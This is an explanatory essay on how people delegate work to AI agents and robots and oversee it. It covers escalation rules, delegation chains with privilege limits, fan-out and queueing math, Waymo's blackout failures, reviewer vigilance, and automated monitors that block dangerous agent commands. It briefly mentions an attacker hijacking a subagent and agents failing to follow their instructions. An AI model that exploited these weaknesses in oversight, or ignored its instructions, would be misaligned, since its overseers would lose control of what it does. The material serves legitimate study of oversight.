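Asking him for the best wait helps less than it would if he answered truthfully. If she believed his figure, he would add six minutes to it. If she then subtracted six, he would add twelve. She therefore can't rely on an exact figure, and the most he can credibly tell her is whether the best wait is under or over 18 minutes. She chooses nine minutes if it is under and 39 if it is over. When the best wait is exactly 18 minutes, he wants 24, which is equally far from both of her choices, so he has no reason to mislead her. The average squared error is 111, about three times the error under delegation.

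In this example, delegation remains best until the supervisor's preference differs from the director's by about 17 minutes. Beyond that, the director does better to ignore him and choose 30 minutes herself. She can also delegate but forbid any wait longer than 54 minutes, which lowers the average squared error from 36 to about 31 because the limit restrains him only when the best wait is already long. The advantage of delegation would shrink if she could check his claim, for instance through a robot's camera.

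*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) uses a model to test whether decisions that have to fit together need to be made centrally. Two division managers each know their own local conditions. Each division's decision should suit those conditions and also match the other division's decision. The managers can either talk to each other and decide separately, or report to a headquarters that decides for both.

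Suppose robots from two districts share a narrow bridge, and the districts' schedules should match. The more matching matters, the more reason each supervisor has to tell the other accurately what he plans. But he also has more reason to exaggerate his local needs to headquarters, because headquarters will impose similar schedules on both districts and he wants them closer to his own. So however much matching matters, the supervisors can coordinate better than headquarters if each cares enough about the other's results. Headquarters does better when matching matters and each supervisor cares mainly about his own district.

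Agents that one company trains and instructs may share goals closely enough to coordinate without a centre, but those of competing companies may not. However, the model has only two divisions, whereas ten districts that all had to agree with each other would need 45 separate conversations.

### A rule for escalating cases

Common cases can still be dangerous to delegate if a mistake is expensive. A simple rule compares what the organisation gains from a better decision with what it costs to get one. Escalation is worthwhile if

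(local error rate − central error rate) × cost of a mistake > cost of escalation

Suppose a robot decides wrongly in 3% of cases and a supervisor in 1%, and that passing a case up costs $12 in delay and the supervisor's time. If a mistake costs $500, escalation reduces the expected loss by $10 (2% of $500), which is less than $12, so the robot should decide. If a mistake costs $5,000, escalation reduces the expected loss by $100, so the supervisor should decide. Escalation breaks even when a mistake costs $600.

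A mistake is more serious when no one can undo it. A robot that takes the wrong street can turn round, but one that leaves a parcel of medicine with a stranger cannot easily get it back. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter control over agents for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email.

The rule also depends on the supervisor examining each case. If she studies only one in four and approves the robot's proposal in the rest, escalation reduces the error rate by half a percentage point instead of two. Escalation then saves money only if a mistake costs more than $2,400.

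The robot's average error rate is a poor basis for deciding what to escalate if the robot can recognise doubtful cases. Suppose a mistake costs $500 and the robot makes 30 mistakes in 1,000 cases. Escalating all 1,000 would prevent 20 mistakes, saving $10,000 at a cost of $12,000. But suppose the robot marks 100 cases as doubtful, and these include 24 of its 30 mistakes. If the supervisor still gets only 1% of those cases wrong, escalating just the marked ones prevents 23 mistakes, saving $11,500 at a cost of $1,200. The robot's error rate on the remaining 900 cases is about 0.7%, which is lower than the supervisor's, so escalating them would not be justified however much a mistake cost.

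The company can therefore gain more from a robot that estimates its own uncertainty well than from a more carefully chosen dollar threshold. To find out whether the robot does this, someone has to check a sample of the cases it did not mark.

### Mission command and lost communications

Armed forces have long had to delegate decisions because orders may arrive late or not at all. The US Army's approach, set out in its 2019 doctrine publication *Mission Command*, has roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander tells subordinates the purpose of an operation and the result she wants, called the commander's intent, and leaves them considerable freedom over how to achieve it. If the situation changes and they cannot reach her, they are supposed to act on the intent even if that means departing from the plan.

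The US Air Force kept more decisions at the centre. For decades its principle was centralised control and decentralised execution. An air operations centre planned missions for a whole region and issued them in a daily air tasking order, and crews decided how to fly them. The Air Force centralised control because aircraft can move quickly to wherever they are needed most. In North Africa in 1942 and 1943, Allied commanders had wasted that advantage by dividing aircraft among ground units.

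The arrangement depends on the order reaching everyone in time. During the 1991 Gulf War the order was hundreds of pages long, and American aircraft carriers lacked a compatible link to receive it electronically, so aircraft flew copies to them. An enemy that jammed communications or bombed the operations centre could have disrupted delivery much more.

In 2021 the Air Force changed the principle in its basic doctrine publication, *The Air Force*, to centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. One commander still holds overall authority and sets priorities, but under distributed control can hand much of the planning and direction of missions to subordinate headquarters in different places. In terms of the four functions of control, the centre still sets the goals, but more of the individual decisions can be made elsewhere.

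The commander can also decide in advance which powers pass down when contact fails. Air Force doctrine calls these conditions-based authorities. A delivery company could do the same by letting a supervisor close streets in her district to robots if she has been unable to reach the director for ten minutes.

Lost contact also changes the calculation for a single case, because the robot must wait for the link to return before it can escalate. For a $5,000 mistake, the expected loss is $150 if the robot decides and $50 if the supervisor does. Escalation still costs $12, so the robot should wait only if the extra delay would cost less than $88.

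Even the gravest decisions have sometimes been delegated in these circumstances. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach him. This protects against the loss of the centre, but a commander may wrongly believe that the conditions for acting have been met. Those conditions therefore have to be ones that a subordinate can check reliably without contact with the centre.

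Doctrine publications prescribe how forces should operate and are not evidence that mission command works. Mission command also relies on officers who have trained together and know how their commander thinks. AI agents that run on the same model may agree on what a commander intends without that experience, even when they are all wrong.

### A framework for delegation between AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose a procedure for delegation in which either party can be a person or an AI agent. It covers a task from start to finish, and its main parts are assessment, limits on authority, verification and accountability.

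The delegator first considers how much harm a failure in the task would do, how uncertain the work is, whether it can be reversed, how much private information it needs and how easily the result can be verified. It then splits the task into parts and hands over a part only if its outcome can be checked precisely, a rule Tomašev and colleagues call contract-first decomposition. If a part's output is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator divides that part again until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as an automated software test.

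The delegator next looks for someone to do each part, considering candidates' current workload, resources and past results. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that a central register of agents would scale and prefer markets in which agents and people bid for tasks. The resulting agreement states what the delegate must produce, what it may spend, how it will report progress and how much freedom it has, which can range from following a narrow specification to setting its own subgoals and recruiting others. The delegator can skip this preparation for short, predictable tasks of little importance, where it could take more effort than the task is worth.

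An agent can hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For dangerous work, it receives access only when needed and only for the duration of the task, with a person's prior approval if necessary. Each agent that delegates further must pass on less authority than it holds, a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation.

Suppose the delivery company's planning agent can spend $10,000 and read every customer's address. It asks a scheduling agent to arrange deliveries in one district and gives it a budget of $500 and the addresses there. The scheduling agent then asks another company's mapping agent to find accessible routes and gives it read access to a street map, but no money or addresses. An attacker who takes over the mapping agent can return bad routes but cannot spend the budget or steal the customer list.

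These limits also guard against the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing permissions it legitimately holds. If an agent's behaviour becomes suspicious or its reputation drops suddenly, the system should immediately cancel its permissions and any it has passed down the chain.

The delegator accepts and pays for the work only if it passes verification. The delegator can inspect the result itself or hire an independent auditor. In some cases the delegate can prove cryptographically, without revealing the data, that it ran a particular program correctly. The framework also allows several agents to judge a result separately, with a reward for those in the majority. This offers little protection if the agents share a blind spot, because the majority is then rewarded for the same mistake.

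In a chain of delegation, each agent checks the work of the next. The scheduling agent checks the routes and signs a statement that they passed. The planning agent then checks the schedule and the signed statement, but not the routes. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that it is true. If 5% of the routes contain an error and the scheduling agent catches 80% of those errors, 1% of the routes reach the planning agent with an error and a valid signature. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify how intermediate agents monitor their delegates. This would make such errors rarer, but the centre would have to trust another party.

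*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a procedure but does not test it against simpler ones. Engineers have long used some of its parts, such as limiting programs to the permissions they need. But experience with the separate parts cannot show whether they work together in long chains of agents, or whether their benefits justify the extra negotiating, checking and record-keeping. A useful test would run the same tasks with and without the full procedure and compare errors, costs and the number of cases referred to people.

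Contract-first decomposition can also lose part of what the centre wanted when it splits a task into verifiable pieces. The delivery company could divide "be considerate towards pedestrians" into a maximum speed, a minimum distance and a rule for giving way. Each part would be easy to check, but a robot could satisfy all of them and still frighten someone by following her home. Tomašev and colleagues accept that subjective tasks can lead to disputes even with precise criteria, and provide for panels of people or AI agents to settle them.

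### Who answers for the decision

In the proposed framework, responsibility follows the chain of agreements. If the mapping agent's error spoils the schedule, the planning agent holds the scheduling agent responsible, and the scheduling agent seeks compensation from the mapping agent. None of them can escape its obligations by blaming a subcontractor. A permanent record of who delegated what to whom lets an investigator trace the decision.

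The person at the start of a long chain can hardly inspect every agent in it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. The scheduling agent might reach such a point before it hires the mapping company.

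An AI agent has no money unless someone provides it, and no court can punish it as it would a person or a company. When an agent accepts responsibility, a person, company or insurer therefore has to take on the liability. In the 2024 case *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible after the chatbot on its website misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case involved one company and one program, so it does not settle how a court would divide responsibility among the owners of several agents.

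Contracts between delegates also do not settle what the company owes to outsiders. Suppose a robot injures a pedestrian because of a faulty route, and a court orders the delivery company to pay her $50,000. If the mapping company's contract limits its liability to $10,000, the delivery company must pay at least $40,000 itself. If the mapping company is bankrupt, the delivery company may recover nothing.

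Under US Army doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for what subordinates do with it. The commander chose what to delegate and could have set different limits. If an organisation names a human supervisor as responsible for every automated decision, a supervisor who merely receives an agent's finished decision may have had neither power. Tomašev and colleagues adopt Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which a person without meaningful control takes the blame for an automated system. To avoid one, the delivery company has to record who set the robot's limits, what information reached the supervisor, and whether she had the time and authority to stop it.

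## How many automated systems one person can supervise

The rule for escalating a case assumes that a supervisor is free when a robot contacts her. Whether she is free depends on how many robots she oversees and how many need her at once.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Roboticists calculate fan-out, the number of robots or agents one person can operate at once, from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. Suppose a robot can work alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. During those nine minutes, the operator can help nine other robots for a minute each. Counting the first robot, she can operate ten:

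fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Garicano's formula for a manager's span also gives 100 robots per supervisor, because each delivery robot works alone for 475.2 minutes of a shift and needs 4.8 minutes of help.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use these quantities to judge how well a robot's design saves human attention. They warn that a designer can lengthen neglect time without any benefit. A robot that drives at half speed takes twice as long to reach the next obstacle, so its operator can ignore it for longer, but it also takes longer to reach its destination. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might work alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take the operator more time than it saves.

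The formula also omits some limits. When there are only two targets to find, a third robot adds nothing, and robots that start in the same corner get in each other's way. The operator has to remember what each robot was doing, so interaction time rises as she supervises more robots. If remembering adds half a minute to each interaction in the example, fan-out falls from ten to seven.

### Waiting for the operator

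In the basic formula, the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each vehicle can run for nine minutes without attention and then needs one minute of the operator's time, one operator can supervise 10 vehicles. Adding a minute of waiting lowers this number, called the fan-out, to 5.5. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that it needs help. Researchers call this failure to notice a loss of situation awareness, and it can come from boredom as well as overload.

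The formula treats waiting to be noticed and waiting in a queue alike, which overstates the time lost to queues. If the operator takes a minute to notice a stopped vehicle, she helps no vehicle during that minute, so it is lost just as if she had spent it working. But while a vehicle waits in a queue, she is helping another one, and the formula has already counted that minute as interaction.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had to destroy targets on a schedule, and used one of four versions of the planning software. The versions ranged from a plain table of times to a program that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Everyone completed an easier session, with seven events that required a change of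 plan, and a harder session, with 13 such events.

Failure to notice a problem accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. One version of the software highlighted future periods when several drones would need attention at once, and suggested schedule changes. In the harder sessions, its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that already needed attention.

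When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder sessions into their formula, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Even with the version that acted unless someone vetoed it, which left operators to handle only exceptions, the drop was 36%. Because every participant supervised four drones and only three people used each version, the experiment is better evidence for the cause of the drop than for its size.

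*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) tests a new model against the two most common ones and also finds that those two overestimate fan-out. The new model distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below it as the operator's estimate becomes less accurate. In the nine-minute example, an operator who trusts the robot for only four minutes interrupts it too early and can manage five robots instead of ten. If she trusts it for 14 minutes, it stands idle for five minutes in every 15.

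Running an operator at her maximum fan-out may be a mistake. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, had 48 people search simulated buildings for mines, either alone or in pairs. In the harder version, with 14 robots, the members of a pair each operated over a third fewer robots than people working alone. They also reported less mental effort and answered 42% more of the questions from a simulated commander. But pairs found only about 30 mines on average, compared with 28 for people working alone, possibly because the remaining mines were harder to find.

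Whetten and colleagues then simulated the effect of spare time. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one operator with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication. The less busy operators could help a robot before its performance fell to the minimum. The simulation assumes that early help improves performance, so it illustrates the benefit of spare time but does not prove it.

### One commander and a hundred robots

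Some of the best evidence for a much larger fan-out comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop robot swarms for fighting in cities. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes one team's part in the final field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One swarm commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed small ground robots and drones around a mock town. On the main test days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles ready, and added simulated ones that the commander handled in the same way.

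The vehicles searched buildings for printed tags that stood for clues, enemies, explosives and an important target, which they had to secure. Some tags could disable a vehicle that came close. The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so vehicles were constantly returning and setting out again.

Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, a program combined these readings with an assumed value for visual effort into a workload score from 0 to 100. Scores of 60 or more counted as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores from 12 shifts, 377 (3.1%) were that high.

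The commander was overloaded in bursts. On the day DARPA invited visitors, the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible for the first 35 minutes, and 16% of the scores in that period showed overload. The longest continuous overload on any shift lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, while the team was restarting a faulty system with just 30 simulated vehicles. The number of vehicles alone was therefore a poor guide to the commander's workload.

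The commander could direct so many robots alone by mostly assigning tasks to groups, such as surveying a particular building. A program then chose nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and the vehicles planned their own routes. In The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, Adams describes the commander's job as selecting a play and making minor adjustments to it.

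The fan-out formula assumes that every robot needs help separately. With group orders, the commander's work depends instead on the number of tasks. In the nine-minute example, an operator who can manage ten robots could manage ten groups of ten, or 100 robots, if the robots in each group carry out a shared order.

That advantage disappears when robots need individual attention. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when unable to rely on the program to choose vehicles. On one shift, the program was assigning real and simulated drones to the same orders, and the commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. The highest workload score of the exercise, 70, came while a commander was trying to work out which vehicles were blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled.

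Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with an emphatic yes, but the trial included only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system. The 3.1% figure is also rough, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker, the noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and the program that calculated the scores was trained on data from people supervising a single aircraft. Even an accurate workload score would not measure how much the commanders missed.

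The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and operated the system that passed orders to the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team that divided its human work into five roles. Its commander planned the mission but did not direct the vehicles, and a separate operator reported to the commander. Dividing the work also has drawbacks. On the last shift at Fort Campbell, both commanders controlled the swarm together, each taking half of the team's area. One found the work lighter, but the other found it heavier because of the extra talking and the effort of working out whose orders had caused what.

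### Why waits grow before everyone is busy

When several supervisors answer requests from many robots, the basic measure of how busy they are is the load:

load = requests per minute × minutes per request / supervisors

At a load of 0.5, supervisors are busy half the time. Above 1, requests arrive faster than supervisors can handle them, so the queue keeps growing. Queues also form below 1 because requests arrive at irregular intervals. Supervisors cannot save idle time from a quiet spell for a busy one, and at a high load they have little idle time to catch up.

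Queueing theory, which grew out of the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang's work on telephone exchanges, gives formulas for the average wait. The table assumes that requests arrive at random, independently of one another, and that they take a minute on average to handle, some much less and others much more.

| Load | Average wait, one supervisor | Average wait, ten supervisors sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
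| 0.5 | 1 minute | under 1 second |
| 0.7 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 0.9 | 9 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 0.95 | 19 minutes | 1 minute 39 seconds |

Raising one supervisor's load from 0.5 to 0.7 adds a little over a minute to the wait, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten minutes. The wait is shorter when supervisors share a queue, because no request waits for a busy supervisor while another is idle.

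The ten supervisors of the delivery fleet have a load of exactly 1 if they spend the full 4.8 minutes on each case, so they could never catch up after a busy spell. If they worked 10% faster and queues carried over between shifts, a robot would eventually wait an average of about 39 minutes if each district had its own supervisor, or about three minutes if the whole city shared one queue. With a shared queue, the company would lose some local knowledge, since a supervisor from another district would not know about Friday's sports day.

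### Waymo's assistants and the San Francisco blackout

The robotaxi company Waymo has a shared queue of this kind. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about one assistant for every 43 vehicles, although the fleet presumably includes cars that are parked or charging.

A car requests help when its software is uncertain about something, an assistant replies with advice, and the software decides whether to follow it. The assistants do not drive the cars, and they spend no time watching cars that are working properly. The drawback is that a car has to detect when it needs help, because there may be nobody watching it.

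The arrangement failed to keep up on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service.

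Traffic signals began to go dark around noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings were losing power. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and assistants took longer to answer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or return them to its depots. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still off.

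Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, which the regulator defines as stops of two minutes or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these, and staff or others had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car.

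Waymo says the 1,593 stops may include some caused by heavy traffic, other drivers' erratic behaviour and ordinary road conditions, so the total does not measure how often a car was stuck at a dark signal. It also says it is not always possible to tell whether a car needed the help it received. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings therefore probably went smoothly, but the company did not say how many of the stops were at those signals.

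Invented rates can illustrate how such a surge can overwhelm a service that normally has spare capacity. Suppose that each of 3,000 cars makes a request every 20 minutes and each request takes an assistant 20 seconds. Those 150 requests a minute are enough work for 50 assistants, so a staff of 70 would be busy about 71% of the time. With that many assistants sharing a queue, hardly any cars wait.

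Now suppose that 829 of the cars enter a blackout and each start asking for help every five minutes, while the rest carry on as before. Requests rise to about 274 a minute, which would need 91 assistants, so the load on the 70 is 1.31. The queue grows by about 64 cars a minute at first, but eventually levels off because waiting cars make no further requests. If the assistants answer in order of arrival, each car eventually waits about two minutes and 20 seconds, and nearly a third of the cars in the blackout are standing still at any moment. Cars in other cities wait just as long because they depend on the same assistants.

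The ratio stays at 43 cars per assistant throughout this example, but it does not measure how many cars will need help at once, so it cannot show whether there are enough assistants. The waiting times in the table assume that requests are independent, which is false in a blackout, when hundreds of cars need help for the same reason. The company would need 128 assistants to bring the load back to 0.71 during the blackout, and they would be idle more than 60% of the time on an ordinary day.

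Waymo chose to reduce and anticipate demand. It added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can respond sooner. It also added a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they can send fewer requests. In the illustration, if cars in the marked region sent requests every ten minutes instead of every five, the load would fall to 0.91 and 70 assistants could keep up.

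The second fix is to let the cars decide more for themselves. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. The earlier rule for escalation supports this up to a point. Requests take longer to answer when the queue is long, so a car should handle more cases itself when the assistants are busy, but only if it crosses a dark junction nearly as safely without confirmation as with it.

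### What other companies told Senator Markey

Outsiders can't estimate the load on a company's assistants without knowing how often its vehicles send requests for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that operate autonomous vehicles for this figure: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose it. Outsiders can therefore calculate Waymo's ratio of staff to vehicles but not the load on its assistants, and they can't tell how close any of the seven companies is to a backlog.

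Their other answers differed. Only Waymo employed assistants overseas, and they made up half of its remote assistance workforce. Those assistants needed a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's assistants can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, while the other companies' assistants generally give guidance and leave the steering and braking to the vehicle.

The companies also reported different delays in the connection between vehicle and assistant. Waymo gave one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Nuro gave 200, and Motional gave 300 from the vehicle to the assistant and 80 in the other direction. May Mobility reported a usual delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

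The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats these delays as a serious safety risk. They matter most for remote driving, since a car at 10 miles an hour travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. For a stationary car that needs advice, they matter far less than time spent in the queue, since a two-minute stop is 400 times as long as a 300-millisecond delay. Several companies said their vehicles are often designed to pull over or otherwise reach a low-risk state if they cannot communicate with an assistant in time, which would at least keep a waiting car from blocking a junction.

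Assistants can answer promptly and still be wrong. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Workload measures only whether assistants have time to answer, and a company that hurries them to shorten the queue may get worse answers.

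### Supervising software agents

The same arithmetic applies to people who supervise AI agents, though they spend their time on different things. Olsen and Goodrich suggest measuring fan-out by giving a person more robots than she can use and counting how many are working acceptably at any moment. Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to every employee hour is a similar measure of how many agents people run, but it includes work of any quality, so it doesn't show how many they supervise well.

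A person supervising agents may spend most of her interaction time reading their results. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and she needs ten minutes to read the result and assign the next task. Her fan-out is four, and she gets through six results an hour. If a new version of the agent finishes in 15 minutes, her fan-out drops to 2.5, because each agent needs her sooner. The faster agents don't increase the number of results she gets through, which is still six an hour.

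Software agents can also need help all at once, as the cars did in San Francisco. If 20 agents use the same database and it goes offline, their supervisor may receive 20 questions within a minute. She can answer them together if she recognises the common cause, much as a swarm commander gives one order to a group. But she has to review 20 different pieces of finished work separately, and to get through more than six an hour, she has to read less of each one or leave some unread.

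## Checking delegated work: sampling, reviewers and automated monitors

A supervisor who can't read everything her agents produce has to decide what to check and when. She can approve each action beforehand, review only the exceptions, inspect a random sample, or judge the results. These methods take very different amounts of work, and each misses a different kind of mistake.

### Four ways to check

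Approving each action can prevent harm instead of discovering it afterwards, but it takes the most work. The delivery fleet meets 100,000 cases a shift. If a person spent ten seconds on each, the company would need about 35 people who did nothing else, and each robot would have to stop and wait for an answer. Approval also misses harm that builds up through steps that each look acceptable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. Approving every reply would defeat the secretary's purpose, and occasionally reviewing overall patterns would not give enough detail to show whether it was keeping to the head's standards.

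Reviewing only exceptions limits the work to those cases, which for the fleet are the 1,000 that robots escalate each shift. A company can also write rules that select exceptions, such as every refund above $100. Reviewers who check only exceptions miss errors that robots make with high confidence and faults that no rule anticipated.

A random sample can reveal both of these, and the company decides how much effort to put into it. Checking 300 cases at a minute each takes five hours. The sample is useful for finding out that something needs fixing, but it leaves nearly all the faults in place, because the robots have already acted by then and 300 cases are only 0.3% of the shift.

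Judging work by its results is easiest when a measure such as delivery time already exists, and it works for a fleet of any size. But delivery time doesn't show whether a robot squeezed past pedestrians to meet its target. Results can also come too late to help, as when a parcel of medicine has already been left with a stranger.

### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a share *p* of all cases contains a fault, and someone checks *n* cases chosen at random. The chance that one case is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is therefore

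1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If reviewers recognise only 70% of the faults in the cases they check, 0.7*p* replaces *p*. The table shows how many cases someone must check to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fault.

| Fault rate | Reviewers catch every fault | Reviewers catch 70% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 42 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 427 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,279 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 428,000 |

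Dividing three by the fault rate approximates the middle column. The formula also works in reverse. If all 299 cases checked are sound, the company can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%, which still allows up to 1,000 faults a shift in this fleet.

Sampling can control common faults but not rare disasters. Suppose that once in 100,000 cases, or about once a shift, a robot drives onto a railway crossing as the barriers come down. For a 95% chance of finding one such case, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 cases, as many as the fleet meets in three shifts. At a minute each, this would take 5,000 hours, and the company would almost certainly hear of an accident or near miss with a train before the reviewers found the fault.

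The company can review fewer cases if it knows which deliveries could have a rare fault. Suppose the fault is handing medicine to the wrong person, and one delivery in 100 contains medicine. A fault rate of 1 in 100,000 overall is then 1 in 1,000 among deliveries of medicine, so reviewers need 2,995 cases instead of 300,000. This doesn't help with a fault that nobody has thought of.

The arithmetic also depends on the sampled cases resembling later ones. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents weaken this assumption. A sample can represent the whole only if the range of possible behaviour has limits, but agents choose their own tools and information sources. An agent that remembers earlier work may also behave differently a week later, even if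 nobody has announced a change. Richard and colleagues suggest making narrower claims about such systems and setting conditions under which test evidence expires. For the delivery company, a clean sample from March would be weak evidence after a software update in April.

### What human reviewers miss

A reviewer's detection rate also varies. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer for two hours, as a radar operator watches a screen, and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Psychologists call the ability to keep noticing rare signals vigilance.

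People who approve the actions of AI agents also seem to become less vigilant as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

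The testers had little to lose because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for careful people protecting their own data. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it timed the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, those who had already seen 50 requests may have included a disproportionate number of people who click through them quickly.

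In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. This figure alone is little evidence of whether they check the requests, since most are probably harmless. Their rejection of 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval is more informative. Users may reject a plan because they want a better one rather than because it is dangerous, but they have evidently read it.

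Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn off permission checks. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set standing permissions so broad that the agent could run practically any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled altogether.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve individual actions less often than new users do, but interrupt the agent more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step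 to watching and stepping in when needed. Part of the rise in interruptions would occur even if experienced users watched no more closely, because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing and has less need to interrupt. The most common reason people gave for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures don't measure how often users should have interrupted but did not.

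The agent also raises some exceptions itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It may still have asked unnecessary questions or failed to ask important ones.

The same study suggests that human approval would be most useful for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a company that asked people to approve just those would send them about one action in 125. However, Claude made this estimate, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff could not inspect the customers' data themselves.

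Even an attentive reviewer may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should count for more. Richard and colleagues argue that agents make this worse because they change over time and pass work to each other, so the operator's understanding of what the system is doing goes out of date. They conclude that an operator's presence is not proof of oversight. They base this argument on a review of testing methods and did not measure how operators behave.

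Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human work to before and after the agent acts. The person in charge first sets rules, limits, values and the conditions under which the agent must consult her. During the work, she steps in only when one of those conditions arises. Afterwards, she inspects what the agent did, including the reasons it recorded, and revises the instructions. This can fail if the instructions are incomplete, the software translates them badly, the agent doesn't comply, or the inspection misses something. The proposal is philosophical and nobody has tested it as a whole, but the high rejection rate for plans gives it some support.

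### Automated monitors and tiers

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%, and did as well late in a session as early on. People caught only six commands that the monitor allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

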